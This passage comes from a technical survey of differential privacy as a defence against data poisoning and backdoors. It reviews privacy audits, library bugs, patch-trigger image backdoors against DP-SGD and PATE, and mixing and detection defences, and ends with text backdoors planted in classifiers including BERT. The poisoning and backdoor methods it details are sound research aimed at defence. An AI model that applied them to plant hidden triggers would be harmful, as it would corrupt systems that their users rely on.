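Two years later, Nasr and colleagues used their better formula to show that the attacker does not need to control the data set. They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 to 79% accuracy with a stated epsilon of 8. An attacker who chose one gradient per step and saw the model after every step measured an epsilon of 7.09. Choosing images instead of gradients worked almost as well against one type of network, as long as the attacker could watch the training. An attacker who planted one image at the start and saw only the finished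 model measured about 1.6.

An audit can give a fairly tight result even when the attacker sees only the finished model. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) let the attacker choose the starting weights, which the privacy proof also permits. At a stated ε of 10, they measured 6.48 on the full MNIST data and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. Anyone who publishes a network for others to fine-tune has some of this control over the starting weights.

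In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) estimated how much privacy a developer gains by releasing only the finished model. Assuming that the planted example's gradient stays the same throughout training, they calculated an ε of 6.34 on CIFAR-10, compared with 8 from the standard analysis. Using attacks, they measured only 1.7. Hiding the intermediate models therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 8 and 1.7, at least on this assumption. The rest arises because real networks are harder to exploit, or because the attacks are weaker than they could be.

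| Attacker | Stated ε | Measured ε | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an ordinary record, sees the finished model's outputs | 4 | 0.31 | Nasr and colleagues, 2021 |
| Plants a bad image, sees only the finished model | 8 | 1.7 | Steinke and colleagues |
| Chooses the starting weights, sees only the finished model | 10 | 4.96 | Annamalai and De Cristofaro |
| Chooses a gradient at each step, sees every model | 8 | 7.09 | Nasr and colleagues, 2023 |
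| Also builds the whole data set | 4 | 3.6 | Nasr and colleagues, 2021 |

Steinke and colleagues also found that the stated ε can change greatly while the measured ε barely changes. Smaller batches raised the stated ε on CIFAR-10 from 8 to 14, but the measured value fell from 1.7 to 1.6. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on a set of conversations, the stated ε rose from 8 to 26, while the measured value fell from 2.1 to 2.0. Two models with very different stated ε may therefore be about equally hard to influence with current attacks.

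Assuming that the intermediate models stay secret is not enough to turn this into a general guarantee. The same researchers constructed a model and a data set in which the final weights store a record of every training step. An attacker who sees only the finished model then measures the full standard ε. The construction is very artificial, but a guarantee for all data sets has to cover it.

### Leaving a trace and doing damage

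A privacy attacker only needs to detect the planted example, while a poisoner needs the model to misbehave. Suppose, for illustration, that poison raises the chance that a trained model misreads a stop sign from 1 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000. Enough training runs would prove that ε is at least about 3, which is a serious privacy leak, but the poisoned models would still read the sign correctly 99.8% of the time. The strongest attacker of 2021 is an extreme case, since the planted gradient was easy to detect in a model that never learned anything.

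The same distinction reconciles two results on clipping, because a clipped example can be easy to detect from the trained model without changing the prediction that the attacker cares about. Nasr and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with clipping and no noise, with and without one extra image that was blank or mislabelled. They measured an ε of at least 23.4 at C = 0.1 and 41.0 at C = 10. The most their test could show was 44. They concluded that clipping provides no privacy. Hong and colleagues had found that clipping at 0.1, also without noise, cut the success of a targeted attack on Purchase-100 by a factor of five.

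A poisoner who only contributes data is weaker in most respects than the attacker in the proof, because they cannot set gradients directly and usually cannot observe training (participants in federated learning can do both). But these audits plant one example, or at most eight, while a poisoner may plant hundreds. Group privacy gives no useful limit for that many examples, even at a true ε of 0.1. A low measured ε is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a large attack.

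There is almost no gap between the proven bounds and what the attacker described in the proof can achieve, so better accounting alone cannot make the bounds much stronger. The gap is large for an attacker who can only poison data. This is partly because such an attacker faces real obstacles, such as having to act through the network's own gradients, but the size of the gap also depends on the best attack anyone has tried. On Fashion-MNIST without noise, a new attack and fixed starting weights raised the estimate from 0.11 to 4.54, so a first estimate can be far off.

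### When the code is less private than its label

All these comparisons assume the stated ε is correct, which depends on the code. Nasr and colleagues planted three typical mistakes in DP-SGD code with a stated ε of 1.27 and checked whether their audit could detect them. The first was clipping the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient, which gave a measured ε above 35. The second was drawing the noise from only 100 possible random seeds, which they chose because a standard DP-SGD example for the software library JAX had contained a similar error. The third was adding too little noise, which the audit detected even when the true ε was only 1.57.

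Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found errors in several widely used open-source privacy libraries, including faulty data preparation and parameters used in the wrong place. They also tested Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD. On a small data set they measured an ε of about 2.5 where Opacus reported about 1.2, although its figures for large data sets were accurate.

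*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) traced one such discrepancy to the last step of the algorithm, in which the trainer divides the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size. Standard proofs leave this step out, which is harmless if the divisor is the same with and without the extra example, because anyone could do the division afterwards. But many programs calculate the divisor as the sampling probability times the number of training examples. Adding one example to N then shrinks the noise in every coordinate by one part in N + 1. This change is too small to notice in a single coordinate, but an observer who sees a million coordinates can estimate the size of the noise very precisely.

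Wang and colleagues audited the DP-SGD step of four published methods, three of them built on Opacus, with images from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. All four leaked more than their stated guarantees allow. The test conditions were extreme: a single training step on data sets of four and five images, where one extra image changes the noise by a fifth. For the full 60,000 images of MNIST, they had only a theoretical analysis. The guarantee they could derive there was noticeably weaker than the stated one for the three Opacus-based methods, and close to it for the fourth. Recent versions of Opacus round the divisor down to a whole number, so adding an example usually leaves it unchanged and the standard guarantee holds. The guarantee can fail when the extra example raises the divisor to the next whole number.

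A wrong ε undermines any proof of robustness that uses it. If a private model misreads the stop sign in 1% of clean runs, then, ignoring δ, the ε of 1.2 that Opacus reported limits that rate to 3.3% with one poisoned example, 11% with two and 37% with three. An ε of 2.5 limits it to 12% with one example and gives no limit below 100% with two. Certificates computed from DP-SGD's noise are also affected. If the code adds half the intended noise, they hold for only about half as many poisoned examples. Experiments are less affected, because a measured attack success rate is valid for the code that produced it even if the reported ε is wrong.

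Some errors help a poisoner more than others. The division error invalidates the proof, but adding one example to 60,000 changes the size of each update by less than 0.002%, which is too little to help make a model misread a stop sign. Replacing an example instead of adding one doesn't change the expected batch size at all. Clipping the batch average, as the 2021 test of Bullseye Polytope probably did, is much more dangerous because it removes the limit on each example's influence.

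## Image backdoors against four kinds of private training

The privacy audits planted at most eight examples, while Razmi and colleagues planted up to 2,500 images with the same backdoor trigger and measured how often the trigger still worked after private training. They tested DP-SGD, PATE (which gets its privacy from a noisy vote among many models), and two methods that protect only the training labels, ALIBI and LP-2ST.

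### Privacy from votes and from noisy labels

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. The trainer splits the private data into separate parts and trains an ordinary network, called a teacher, on each part. The teachers then vote on labels for a set of unlabelled public images, and a new network, the student, learns from those images and labels. Each private example affects only one teacher, so it can change only one vote per image, and noise added to the vote counts hides a change of that size. Each label uses some of the privacy budget, which limits how many labels the student can receive.

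Razmi and colleagues used a later version of PATE, which gives the student no label when the teachers disagree (Papernot, Song and colleagues, *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, 2018). *DPlis* (2021) describes its two steps. The first adds Gaussian noise to the leading class's vote count and checks whether the result passes a threshold. If it does, the second adds separate noise to the counts and returns the class with the highest resulting count.

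Label privacy is weaker than ordinary differential privacy because it covers only data sets that differ in one label and treats the images as public. It can still limit an ordinary backdoor, which gives wrong labels to k images containing a trigger. With their correct labels, these images would not teach the network to link the trigger to the wrong class, and label privacy limits how far the k wrong labels can move the outcome from that case. It gives no protection against clean-label attacks, which change no labels.

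ALIBI represents a label as a row of numbers, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and adds Laplace noise to each number once before training. At ε = 2, the noise is typically as large as the 1. At every training step, ALIBI uses Bayesian inference to estimate which class the noisy row represents.

LP-2ST uses randomised response, which keeps a label with a certain probability and otherwise replaces it with a random other class. With ten classes and ε = 1, this keeps only 23% of labels. LP-2ST therefore trains a first model on part of the data, with labels randomised this way, and uses it to pick the most likely classes for each remaining image. The second stage randomises each remaining image's label among only those classes. If there are two and the original label is one of them, LP-2ST keeps it 73% of the time.

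### The attack

Razmi and colleagues picked a base class and a target class at random. They put a 4×4 patch in the bottom right corner of half the base-class training images and gave those images the target label. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, this meant 2,500 poisoned images, or 5% of the training set. They measured attack success on base-class test images with the patch.

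The MNIST model was a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The CIFAR-10 model used a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet as a fixed feature extractor, and only a new two-layer head was trained. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST, while accuracy on clean images was 91.24% on CIFAR-10 and 98.92% on MNIST. The experiments left out data augmentation (random changes to the training images) because it weakens backdoors by itself and would have made the defences look better.

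### Noise, clipping and the optimiser

With DP-SGD's clipping norm fixed at 1.2, raising the noise multiplier lowered the attack success rate for RMSProp and for plain SGD with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. Accuracy also fell. SGD reduced the attack's success more than RMSProp did, but also lost slightly more accuracy. Because the clipping norm was fixed, the improvement came from the noise, whereas Hong and colleagues had got most of their protection from clipping.

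Tightening the clipping norm had a less regular effect. With the noise multiplier fixed at 5.6, it did not steadily raise or lower either accuracy or attack success, and the pattern differed between the two SGD learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.01, very tight clipping made DP-SGD a worse defence. Razmi and colleagues suspect that a network taking tiny, noisy steps can hardly learn what normal images look like, but still learns a conspicuous patch that is identical in thousands of images.

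Another possible explanation is that a low C left the networks in the worst SGD runs barely trained. Such networks could put base-class images in the target class with or without a patch. DP-SGD's noise has standard deviation σC, so lowering C at a fixed σ shrinks the noise and the clipped gradients together. When most gradients are longer than C, halving C has the same effect on SGD as halving the learning rate. RMSProp largely cancels this effect because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Telling these explanations apart would require the same error rate for private models trained on clean data, which the paper does not report.

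Razmi and colleagues conclude that differences in settings help explain why earlier studies of DP-SGD disagreed. They also point out that a defender who doesn't know the attack has no good way to choose the clipping norm.

The training curves show that DP-SGD resisted the poison mainly in the early epochs. Without privacy noise, the networks' loss on poisoned images fell below their loss on clean images within the first few epochs, so they learned the trigger before the normal task. At ε = 1, they learned the normal task first. Razmi and colleagues suggest stopping training early, before the network fits the poisoned images too.

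### From half a class to a tenth

With half the base class poisoned, DP-SGD gave its best results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. LP-2ST at ε = 1 cut the attack success rate to 39% and had 78% accuracy. With ALIBI, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the attack success rate, so it offered little benefit.

The success of the label methods surprised Razmi and colleagues. They found that making the first model's guesses more decisive in LP-2ST lowered the attack success rate. They suggest that a triggered image still looks like its real class, so the first model ranks both the real class and the target class highly, and the second stage then often restores the correct label.

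Razmi and colleagues then fixed ε at 1 and varied the share of the base class that they poisoned. As the share grew, the attack succeeded more often, but accuracy hardly changed. When they poisoned 10% of the class or less, DP-SGD, ALIBI and LP-2ST all stopped the attack completely but lowered accuracy by about 10%.

In their last comparison, they kept the poison at 10% and looked for the largest ε at which the attack succeeded no more than 1% of the time:

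| Method | Largest ε | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.67% | 140 seconds |
| PATE | infinite (no noise) | 85.02% | 220 seconds |
| ALIBI | 2 (labels only) | 89.53% | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 (labels only) | 79.9% | 58 seconds |

DP-SGD lost only 2.6 points of accuracy against the undefended network. ALIBI lost 1.7 points and trained more than twice as fast, which makes it attractive to someone who only wants to stop attacks that rely on wrong labels. Their values of ε are not equivalent, because ALIBI's guarantee does not cover the images.

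The paper gives the undefended success rate only for the attack on half the class. With a fifth as much poison, that rate may have been lower, so the table doesn't show exactly how much of the result is due to each defence.

### Why PATE did best without its noise

PATE with its noise removed was the best defence against the stronger attack. Without noise, PATE has no privacy guarantee, so privacy can't explain the result. Razmi and colleagues credit the teacher–student structure, especially the threshold. Raising the threshold sharply lowered attack success with very little loss of accuracy.

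The student can learn the backdoor only from patched public images that the teachers label with the target class. Razmi and colleagues set aside 10,000 of CIFAR-10's training images as the public set, some of which carried the patch, and divided the other 40,000 among 200 teachers. The best threshold for giving the student a label was 180 votes. If 100 teachers had learned the backdoor and the other 100 still recognised the base class, both classes would fall far short of 180 votes on a patched image, so the student would get no label for it and learn nothing from it.

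Simple arithmetic largely explains the result at 10%. If the 500 poisoned images were spread evenly, about 400 went to the teachers. Scattered at random, those 400 would reach about 173 of the 200 teachers, leaving 27 to train on clean data. Even if one poisoned image were enough to corrupt a teacher, the target class would usually miss the threshold unless several clean teachers made the same mistake.

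Without noise, PATE loses its privacy guarantee, but a similar argument still gives a certificate like the ones for models trained on separate partitions. Each poisoned private image can change at most one vote, so if no clean teacher would choose the target class for a triggered image, an attacker needs at least 180 poisoned images to get that label to the student.

With half the class poisoned, about ten of each teacher's 200 images had the patch, so practically every teacher was trained on the trigger. Ten examples were probably too few for at least 180 teachers to learn it reliably. Using more teachers gave each one less data and lowered attack success, which supports this explanation, but it also lowered accuracy. *SafeNet* (2022), in which several data owners each train a model and the models vote, relies on the attacker being able to poison only some of the models, so its explanation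 doesn't apply here.

Noise made PATE worse because it damaged the correct labels too. To reduce the attack's success with noise alone, Razmi and colleagues had to add so much to the vote counts that accuracy dropped sharply. At a noise level of 175, almost as large as the total number of votes, ε was still 4 because the student model's training used 10,000 labels from the teachers. The original PATE paper used as few as 1,000. Razmi and colleagues kept the larger number because a smaller one would have discarded much of the poison before the comparison began.

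### Hundreds of poisoned images against a limit of seven

DP-SGD at ε = 2 held the attack to at most 1% with about 500 poisoned images. The proof covers far fewer. Suppose that a private model trained on clean data makes the attacker's mistake 1% of the time, and that δ is 10⁻⁵, the value Razmi and colleagues used. The table compares the limits from group privacy and from the tighter Gaussian calculation described earlier, which is approximate for DP-SGD:

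| Changed examples | Limit from group privacy | Limit from the Gaussian calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 54.6% | 9% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 21% |
| 6 | 99.9995% | 75% |
| 7 | none | 88% |
| 10 | none | 99.6% |
| 500 | none | practically 100% |

With seven or more changes to the training data, group privacy no longer rules out an attack that always succeeds. In practice, the protection ends after two changes. If ε is defined for adding or removing one example, as it usually is for DP-SGD, each poisoned image counts as two changes, so group privacy stops limiting the attack's success rate at four poisoned images.

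Better accounting cannot close a gap this wide, because even the Gaussian calculation cannot rule out near-certain success after about ten changes. To prove that an attack with 500 changes would succeed in fewer than half of training runs, the trainer would need roughly 100 times as much noise, which would probably destroy the model's accuracy.

The measured figure is also uncertain. A proof limits the average over training runs, but Razmi and colleagues mention no repeated runs for DP-SGD, although they averaged the less stable label methods over ten. They also chose ε by looking at the attack success rate, which a real defender would not know. Their appendix lists RMSProp as the optimiser for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 in one place and SGD in another, so it is unclear which produced the result. None of this makes it likely that the true limit is close to seven images, but the result does not show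 that 500 would be safe for other models.

### One patch on a frozen network

The frozen ResNet50 made private training much easier. DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains, and the new head has only about half a million weights, compared with about 24 million in the rest of the network. Training a whole network privately usually reduces accuracy far more. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with carefully tuned DP-SGD reached 57% accuracy at ε = 8, 51% at ε = 4 and 30% at ε = 1. The paper notes that a better architecture might do better, but these results are far below the frozen ResNet50's 88.67% at ε = 2.

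Freezing the features may also have hindered the attacker. The head can respond to the patch only through features already learned from ImageNet, while a network trained in full can learn a new feature for the patch. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the MNIST network had no frozen part and showed similar trends. The set-up also assumes that nobody poisoned the ImageNet model.

Every test used the same visible patch, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence. Against DP-SGD, an attacker could look for a trigger that affects the model in directions where clean gradients hardly vary, as Jagielski and colleagues did. Against PATE, the obvious aim is a trigger that a teacher can learn from one or two images. It is unclear how much such attacks would gain. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) tried to craft poison that would change PATE's answers to many questions and found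 nothing better than mislabelling examples, but it was measuring privacy and did not plant backdoors.

DP-SGD has done much worse against other image attacks. *ECLIPSE* (2024) found it almost ineffective against clean-label poison that lowers a model's general accuracy.

### What later evaluations tested

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison of backdoor defences, reviews 183 papers and tests 16 of the methods in more than 3,000 experiments. It tests neither DP-SGD nor PATE, so there is no direct comparison of either with the 16 methods under the same conditions.

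Their findings are still a reason for caution about Razmi and colleagues' results. Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet, either because the backdoor survived or because accuracy collapsed. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the only two data sets that Razmi and colleagues used. They had tested only 58% against an adaptive attacker. Razmi and colleagues did, however, use typical amounts of poison. Half a CIFAR-10 class is 5% of the training set and a tenth of a class is 1%, which are the two most common rates in the papers reviewed.

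Two smaller evaluations did include DP-SGD. In federated learning, *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) found that private training at ε = 1 substantially reduced a backdoor's success, and that six other defences added little to this protection. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested a text backdoor on a language model with three billion parameters. With DP-SGD at ε = 1, the attack succeeded 2.0% of the time when they poisoned 0.1% of the training set, and 50.2% of the time when they poisoned 1%, the same share as in Razmi and colleagues' test at ε = 2.

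## Noise on the training images, and private models used to find poison

Razmi and colleagues tested noise on gradients, votes and labels. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) instead averages several training images and adds noise to the result. The method does not clip gradients, so clipping cannot explain any protection it gives.

### The method it replaced

DP-InstaHide repairs *InstaHide* (2020), in which Huang, Song, Li and Arora tried to hide private images from whoever trains a network on them. The strongest version of InstaHide blends two private images with four public ones, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. Huang and colleagues could not break it themselves and published 5,000 encoded images as a challenge.

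Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered close copies of all 100 originals in under an hour. They first took absolute values to cancel the sign flips. They then used a neural network to predict which encoded images shared an original, and solved for the pixel values that best fitted the encodings in each group. Blending in more public images made the attack work better, because the sum of many unrelated images resembles Gaussian noise, which they assumed when solving for the pixels. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, showed that data augmentation defeats this attack, then built another that recovers the images despite the augmentation.

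These attacks expose private images and don't concern poisoning. But they mean that InstaHide's privacy can't explain any resistance it has to poison, and Borgnia and colleagues wanted a version with a proof.

### Averaging, noise and the value of ε

DP-InstaHide makes each training example in three steps:

1. Draw k different images at random from the training set.
2. Average their pixel values, and average their labels in the same way.
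3. Add Laplace noise of scale s to every pixel value.

The network then trains on these mixtures in the ordinary way. With n images in the training set and m mixtures, the theorem gives pure differential privacy (δ = 0) with

ε = m · ln(1 + (k/n) · (e^(1/(ks)) − 1)).

A mixture contains any given image with probability k/n. If the image is in the mixture, changing it shifts the average by at most 1/k, and with the noise added, this shift changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^(1/(ks)). Otherwise, the mixture stays the same. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the expression inside the logarithm, and the privacy losses from m mixtures add up.

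For CIFAR-10, Borgnia and colleagues set both n and m to 50,000. The formula then gives these values of ε:

| Noise scale | No mixing (k = 1) | 4 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 2.6 million | 325,000 | 19,000 |
| 16/255 | 256,000 | 211 | 51 |
| 32/255 | 2,800 | 25 | 14 |

Even the smallest ε puts no useful limit on what one poisoned image can do, since e^14 is about 1.2 million. The true values are also much larger. Setting m to 50,000 covers one pass through the data, but the networks trained for 40 epochs, which multiplies every ε by 40. The theorem also assumes that the pixel values of any two images differ by at most 1 in total, but two CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, can differ by up to 3,072. Gradient matching, which changes each value by at most 16/255, can alter an image by up to 193 in total. If the noise scales refer to ordinary pixel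 values, as the fractions of 255 suggest, the worst-case ε for four images at 16/255 is about 600 million per pass.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to an attacker who changes labels. The proof covers the noisy images, but Borgnia and colleagues mention no noise on the averaged labels.

They describe mixing k images as at least k times more private than noise alone. This is correct for a single mixture, but for a whole data set it depends on how the noise alone would be applied. Under the theorem's assumptions, adding noise of scale s = 16/255 once to each image, with no mixing or random draws, would give an ε of 1/s, or about 16, compared with 211 for four-way mixing, because each image would affect only one output.

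### How well mixing stopped the attacks

In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) had already tested mixing images without adding noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after using gradient matching to poison 1% of the images. To make the attack adaptive, they prepared the poison on a network trained with the same defence. They tried mixup, which averages images; CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another; and MaxUp. Their version of MaxUp made four copies of each image with different parts blacked out and trained on the copy with the highest loss.

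| Training | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
| Mixup, 2 images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, 4 images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Mixing four images did almost as well as the noisier DP-SGD against the ordinary attack and kept six more points of accuracy. It had no finite ε because no noise was added to the images. Since there was no clipping either, the defence most likely worked by dilution. When 1% of images are poisoned, a poisoned image in a four-way mixture appears at a quarter of its strength, and the other three images are clean 97% of the time. When the attacker prepared for four-way mixing, the attack's success rate rose from 5% to 55%. Each figure is an average over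 20 runs, so the difference between 40% and 55% in the adaptive column could be chance.

The comparison with DP-SGD is weaker than it looks in the table. In the 2021 paper, Borgnia and colleagues explain that they clipped the gradient of each mini-batch because their network's batch normalisation prevented them from clipping the gradient of each example. The 2020 figures probably come from the same procedure, which doesn't limit the influence of each image. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin clipped each example's gradient and stopped nearly all the gradient-matching attacks, but their models lost more accuracy and they didn't test against an adaptive attacker.

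Adding Laplace noise of scale 16/255 to the images, on top of MaxUp, made the adaptive attack fail completely, but noise also reduced accuracy. Across the combinations that Borgnia and colleagues plotted, validation error ranged from roughly 10% to 30%, compared with 8% for the undefended network. They wrote that the theorem predicts the success of the defence "surprisingly well", because ε and the attack success rate both fall as noise and mixing increase. The trends match, but an ε of 211 can't be used to predict how often 500 poisoned images will succeed, and four-way mixing lowered the adaptive attack's success even without noise, where ε is infinite.

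They also tested mixing without noise on other attacks. Two-way mixup cut the success rate of Poison Frogs from 80% to 5%, but it cut that of Convex Polytope, a forerunner of Bullseye Polytope, only from 95% to 70%. When a tenth of the images in one class had a visible 4×4 patch, mixup reduced the attack's success rate from 46% to 24% and CutMix reduced it to 7%. When every image in the class had the patch, mixup did not help (the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time), while CutMix held the success rate to 14% and raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%. CutMix often cuts the patch out, so the network has to learn what the class looks like, whereas mixup's averaging only makes the patch fainter.

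A later version of *DP-InstaHide* dropped "Provably Defusing" from its title, and its abstract describes the stronger privacy guarantee as a foundation for building defences. Mixing is also hard to combine with DP-SGD itself, because the trainer has to clip each person's gradient separately and a mixed image contains several people's data. *DP-Mix*, by Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues, reports 72.5% accuracy for DP-SGD with ordinary clipping, but only about 50% when examples were clipped in pairs so that they could be mixed. *DP-Mix* instead mixes altered copies of the same image, which keeps each person's contribution separate but no longer dilutes poison with other people's images.

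### Finding poison by its loss

*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) uses a private model to look for poison. A few poisoned examples barely affect such a model, so it should behave like one trained only on clean data. If it hasn't learned the backdoor, it will have a high loss on a stop sign labelled "speed limit". The defender therefore trains privately, ranks the training examples by loss, and flags those with the highest. An ordinary network is a poor detector because it learns the poisoned examples too, so its loss on them falls.

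Du and colleagues define an outlier by comparison with the best possible model for the clean distribution. An example is an outlier if that model's loss on it exceeds its average loss by at least T. They scale losses to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that the private algorithm's expected loss on any input is within ξ of the best model's. If the training set contains n normal examples and c outliers, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

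loss on an outlier − loss on normal data ≥ T − 2 · [ξ + (e^ε − 1 + δ) · √(n · ln(2/γ)/2) + e^(cε) − 1 + c · e^(cε) · δ].

Both losses on the left are averages over the randomness of training. The terms containing cε come from group privacy and grow with the number of outliers, so a defender who expects more poison needs a smaller ε. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model worse at everything and increases ξ, so the best setting is an intermediate one.

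The theorem explains this trade-off but guarantees nothing at realistic settings. T can't exceed 1, so the bracket must be below one half for the bound to rule anything out. With 60,000 training examples and γ = 0.05, the square root is about 333, which requires an ε below about 0.0015, even with no outliers and a perfect learner. The assumption about ξ is also unproven for neural networks. Du and colleagues tested this assumption and found that the private models' losses moved closer to the reference model's as ε and the amount of data grew.

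### Detection with and without noise

Their first test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. They trained it on handwritten digits mixed with some images of letters, then tried to pick out the letters by their reconstruction error. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the percentage of outliers in the data.

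| Training | 0.1% letters | 0.5% letters | 5% letters | 10% letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 92.1 | 84.3 | 72.2 |
| Clipping only | 99.9 | 98.3 | 83.9 | 77.8 |
| σ = 1 | 100 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 81.9 |
| σ = 5 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| σ = 10 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| σ = 50 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 86.6 | 88.5 |

When the data contained many letters, noise improved detection much more than clipping did. Strong noise made detection worse when letters were rare, presumably because the network could no longer reconstruct the digits well either. The useful settings were quite private, with ε at about 0.3 for σ = 5 by a rough Gaussian calculation. However, a tenth of the data is 6,000 letters, far too many for group privacy to give a useful guarantee.

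The backdoor test came out differently. Du and colleagues inverted four pixels in the corner of some MNIST images and gave each the label of the next digit, so that a marked 3 became a 4. They then trained a small convolutional network to classify the digits:

| Training | Detection, 0.5% poison | Detection, 1% | Detection, 5% | Attack success, 5% | Accuracy, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.0 | 27.0 | 14.9 | 98.1% | 99.1% |
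| Clipping only | 91.2 | 92.1 | 95.3 | 0.3% | 97.5% |
| σ = 0.01 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| σ = 0.1 | 92.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 | 0.4% | 97.3% |

The ordinary network became a worse detector as poison increased, because it learned the backdoor more thoroughly. Clipping produced nearly all of the improvement, and noise added at most about three points. The noise was also too weak to provide meaningful privacy, since the same rough calculation gives an ε in the thousands at σ = 0.1. The experiment therefore supports the idea of detecting poison with a model that can't learn it, but provides little evidence about differential privacy.

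The clipped network had already reduced the attack's success to below 0.5%, so a defender could use that network. Detection is useful mainly to someone who wants to delete the poison and train an ordinary network on the remaining data, which might recover the one or two points of accuracy lost to clipping. Detection also takes a lot of computing. Du and colleagues report that an epoch of private training could take up to 80 times as long as an ordinary one.

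### Honest examples that look like poison

An example can count as an outlier whatever its source. An unusual but correctly labelled image can have a high loss for the same reason as a poisoned one, and the detector will flag both. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method exploits the same effect that makes private models less accurate for under-represented groups. Deleting everything the detector flags could therefore remove the few examples from which a later model could learn about those groups.

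Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 60,000 images are poisoned, and the detector catches 95% of them while flagging 1% of the clean ones. It flags 285 poisoned images and 597 clean ones, so about two thirds of the flagged images are clean. Someone has to inspect the flagged images or accept losing the clean ones among them.

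Du and colleagues faced this trade-off in a test on real system logs, with 553,366 normal sessions and 16,838 abnormal ones. The best figures previously reported for DeepLog, an existing detector, were 619 missed anomalies and 833 false alarms. Private training with σ = 0.25 reduced the misses to 123 but raised the false alarms to 1,040. With σ = 1, there were 383 misses and 762 false alarms, both fewer than DeepLog's. Du and colleagues considered extra false alarms acceptable, since an administrator can check an alarm but may never learn of a missed anomaly. That reasoning applies less well when a program automatically deletes examples from a training set.

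Some poison would also escape detection. The images in a gradient-matching attack have correct labels and look almost unchanged, so a clean model's loss on them may be ordinary, and they then wouldn't be outliers by this definition. When Hong and colleagues tested the indiscriminate attack that defeated clipping, their model fitted the poison better than the clean data, so ranking by loss would have marked many clean images as more suspicious than the poison.

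## Language models: what private training has been shown to resist

Most tests of private training as a defence have used images. Text is easier to attack, because a rare word or phrase can serve as the trigger. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used DP-SGD to train text classifiers on backdoored data. To their knowledge, this was the first such test in language processing.

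### Small text classifiers

Xu and colleagues used three data sets: IMDb (25,000 film reviews, positive or negative), DBPedia (560,000 descriptions of Wikipedia entries in 14 classes) and TREC (5,452 short questions, sorted by type of answer). They trained three models on each: a simple one that ignores word order, a small convolutional network, and BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million weights.

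In the black-box attack, they put the words "differential privacy" in front of a few examples of one class and gave them the label of another, so that a negative review became a positive one. They poisoned 100 IMDb reviews, 500 DBPedia entries and 25 TREC questions, less than 0.5% of each training set. Their measure of success is the share of triggered test examples that the model put in the attacker's class, minus the share it put there without the trigger, so a score can fall slightly below zero. The table shows some of the better settings:

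| Data and model | Undefended: accuracy, attack success | Clipping only | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, convolutional | 88.1%, 88.2% | 83.9%, 2.7% | 84.2%, 4.9% |
| IMDb, BERT | 88.2%, 90.7% | 84.8%, −0.9% | 86.4%, 4.3% |
| DBPedia, convolutional | 98.4%, 95.0% | 98.5%, 0.2% | 97.5%, 0.2% |
| DBPedia, BERT | 95.6%, 75.1% | 99.2%, −0.2% | 99.1%, 0.0% |
| TREC, convolutional | 91.0%, 98.7% | 78.2%, 80.2% | 76.4%, 43.2% |
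| TREC, BERT | 95.8%, 100% | 92.8%, 95.0% | 87.2%, 80.2% |

Xu and colleagues describe the last column as noise without clipping. But when the noise is zero, its figures almost exactly match those for clipping at C = 1, so those runs probably used clipping too. On IMDb and DBPedia, the defence nearly eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by about five points or less. On TREC, it failed except at settings harsh enough to ruin the classifier.

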